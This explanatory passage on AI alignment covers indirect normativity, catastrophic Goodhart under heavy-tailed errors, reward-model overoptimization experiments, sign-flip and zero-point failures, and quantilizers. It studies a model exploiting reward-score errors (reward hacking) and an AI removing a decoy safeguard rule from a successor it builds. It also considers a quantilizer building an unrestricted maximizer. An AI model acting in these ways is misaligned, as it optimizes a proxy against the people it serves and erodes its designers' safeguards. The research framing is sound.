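For indirect normativity, the prior has to describe people who have not yet finished deliberating. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a doubt that fits this case, called specification uncertainty. Someone who could write down their exact preferences, given enough time, may be unsure today what they would write. The paper treats the prior as the designer's, though researchers more often treat it as the AI's.

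The AI can narrow this uncertainty by studying what people say and the world they have long been changing to suit themselves. The world is also evidence because evolution has fitted human desires to the environment, as with our need for oxygen. But all this evidence comes from worlds much like ours, so an AI that measures its errors on them will probably underestimate σ for Chorus and shrink its score too little.

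Bayes' rule also doesn't correct the deliberators' own mistakes. If the AI correctly predicts that they would overrate Chorus because of a flaw in their reasoning, the inflated score is correct by the definition of the AI's goal. The deliberators have to correct the flaw themselves before they report.

### When the top score is almost all error

Let a world's score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes huge ones extremely rare. Other errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

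Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares normal errors of the same size with heavy-tailed errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1.

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Half of a high score reflects the world's true value when errors are normally distributed. But if errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary world with one very large error, and such a score suggests a worse world than a moderately high score does. Chained comparisons between worlds can produce heavy-tailed errors because their mistakes multiply, which leads to a roughly lognormal distribution.

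Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If X and V are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

An AI that selects for ever higher scores ends up with worlds no better than average. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

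Companies that train chatbots on human preferences usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Kwa and colleagues also prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. With the errors in the table, for instance, it could behave normally 99.999% of the time and otherwise produce something that scores above a million. Its average score would rise by more than 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003.

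If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose errors occur only in ordinary worlds, with V between −1 and 1, where they are normal with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from an ordinary world with an error of about 9 than from a world worth 10. As the score rises, the average true value of worlds with that score levels off at about 1, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V.

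Kwa and colleagues also tested a small and a medium-sized reward model, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots of that period, but it is little evidence about scores for whole futures.

### What a bounded scale does to errors

A bounded scale rules out huge errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, with the familiar drawback that the AI may ignore very large gains or losses.

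A scale from 0 to 1 limits the size of an error to 1, but that is the whole distance between the worst world and the best. The limit also doesn't stop the AI from selecting worlds that were scored too high by mistake. Suppose one world in a million deserves a score of 1, while one in a thousand is mediocre but gets a score of 1 by mistake. Then about 1,000 of every 1,001 worlds with the top score are mediocre.

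*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) makes a similar objection to Christiano's 2012 proposal. The deliberators may settle on a utility function U′ that is close to the right one, U, but maximizing U′ could still lead to a very different world than maximizing U. The essay allows that U might stand out so clearly that nearly all deliberators would find it, but does not consider this certain enough to risk the future on.

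The objection depends on what "close" means. If U′ is within ε of U for *every* world, the AI's choice can be at most 2ε worse than the best available world, because U′ scores the best world at most ε too low and the chosen world at most ε too high. A scale that is never wrong by more than 0.01 is therefore safe to maximize, but one that is wrong by 0.01 on average may not be, since a few large errors among billions of worlds barely affect the average. Testing the scale on a random sample of worlds would probably miss those errors.

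In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a capable AI tends to cause a catastrophe even though true scores lie between −1 and 1. Most possible outcomes are worth about 0, and the present world is much better than that. The AI maximizes a fixed approximation of people's preferences. Unless this approximation contains an impractically large amount of information about them, its highest-scoring outcome is likely to be one of the many that are worth almost nothing. An AI that acts at random is safe because rearranging the world takes great competence, and a robot with untrained controls, for example, falls over.

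Indirect normativity might supply much more information than designers could write down, because it refers to whole human minds. But the AI's estimates improve only with what it can work out about those minds' verdicts. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

### Measurements of reward over-optimization

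The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained other reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against them, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

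$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on things like the size of the trained reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone.

Using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. So leaving out the explicit score doesn't prevent overoptimization.

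Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much it helps to add comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

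They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2M)\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence and σ is now the standard deviation of the true rewards. When M is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%. Doubling it from a thousand comparisons would take several trillion. The designer should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M, because any further optimization risks exploiting errors.

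Over-optimization occurs even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They suggest this is because the errors probably aren't independent of quality, and answers that exploit them may also be bad in other ways. Aouad and colleagues cite studies, the latest from 2025, in which combining several reward models or adjusting scores pessimistically reduced the damage. All these experiments concern chatbot answers, and the gold standard is itself a model, so the numbers don't apply to worlds. But a designer should expect similar limits when an AI learns the deliberators' values from simple comparisons.

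### Errors at the bottom of the scale

Most errors lead the AI to a world that has little to do with what people value. A reversed sign is far worse, because an AI that maximizes −U uses everything it knows about human values to find the worst world. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues compare ordinary misalignment to cutting down a rainforest for reasons unrelated to the animals in it, which is terrible for them but much better than deliberately torturing them. The sign can flip because of a programming mistake or because a formula divides by a negative number, as anchoring does when a judge prefers the lower anchor.

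A misplaced zero is harmless if the AI scores whole worlds, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change its choices. But it can be disastrous if the AI adds up scores for individual lives. Suppose a good life is worth 1 and a life of misery −1, but the designer sets the zero two points too low, so they count as 3 and 1. If the same resources can support four times as many miserable lives as good ones, the AI will fill the universe with miserable lives, because four of them score 4 in total and one good life scores 3.

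In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. An AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close to one that could destroy it, so he thinks designers can't keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. But worlds worse than extinction are a small fraction of possible outcomes, and an AI has to identify them before it can aim for them.

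Besides the danger of reversal, an extortionist could use a complete scale of human values to find the most effective threat against an AI that can be blackmailed. One possible patch is for the designer to add a decoy, a rule that the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these papers instead of torturing anyone. Yudkowsky expects this to fail because the AI would realize that the event is likely only because its own goal mentions it, and would leave the rule out of any successor it built. A less artificial decoy, such as a harmless event that would happen anyway, might avoid this problem if the AI put only a little effort into preventing the event.

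He prefers that early AIs never represent the full range of human values. They could instead carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects their operators haven't approved. If such an AI learns from labelled examples, people could give extinction and everything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goal would then not single out the worlds worse than extinction.

This conflicts with indirect normativity, which asks the AI to work out human values in full, a goal that Yudkowsky explicitly says an early AI should not have. But even if nothing goes wrong, the single label would lead the AI to accept a risk of torture in place of a risk of extinction if this made the best world even slightly more likely, as would any scale that puts extinction at the bottom. An AI that only protects the deliberators while they think can perhaps do without finer distinctions, as long as it avoids large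 risks of any kind, but one that decides what to do with the whole future needs them. The designer should therefore at least delay giving it the complete scale until the safeguards against reversal are well tested.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an alternative to maximization by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ over ordinary actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Apart from ties at the cutoff, the probability of action a is

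$$P(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative, including costs that the utility function misses,

$$E_P[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

If ordinary plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

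The guarantee weakens much faster than the expected score improves. If the scores of ordinary plans are normally distributed, the average gains are:

| Fraction q | Average gain, in standard deviations | Expected cost at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 10 times ordinary |
| 1% | 2.7 | 100 times ordinary |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1,000 times ordinary |
| One in a million | 4.9 | 1 million times ordinary |

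Quantilizers also limit the damage from heavy-tailed errors. A plan with an extremely high score gets into the top fraction, but it is no more likely to be chosen than an equally ordinary plan that barely qualifies. The AI still needs the distances between worlds on the utility scale to calculate each plan's expected utility.

One worry is that a quantilizer would build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that it will avoid this if such an action is very unlikely under the base distribution γ. That depends on whose actions γ describes, because AI developers routinely build powerful optimizers.

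Taylor shows that quantilizers do badly when they make many choices in a row. If an AI makes a hundred separate choices with q = 50%, a particular combination can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as under γ. The AI should therefore quantilize over whole plans. The guarantee is also weak if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Under γ, the benefits may make up for the harms, but the quantilizer may multiply the harms without increasing the benefits as much, particularly if its scale misses the harms.

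It is hard to say what an ordinary plan is for an AI that shapes the far future, since nobody has carried out such a plan. The designer could define ordinary plans as the ones careful human planners would propose, but nobody knows how often those would end in disaster. The AI would also almost never choose a plan that people would be very unlikely to think of, even if the deliberators would have scored it highest.
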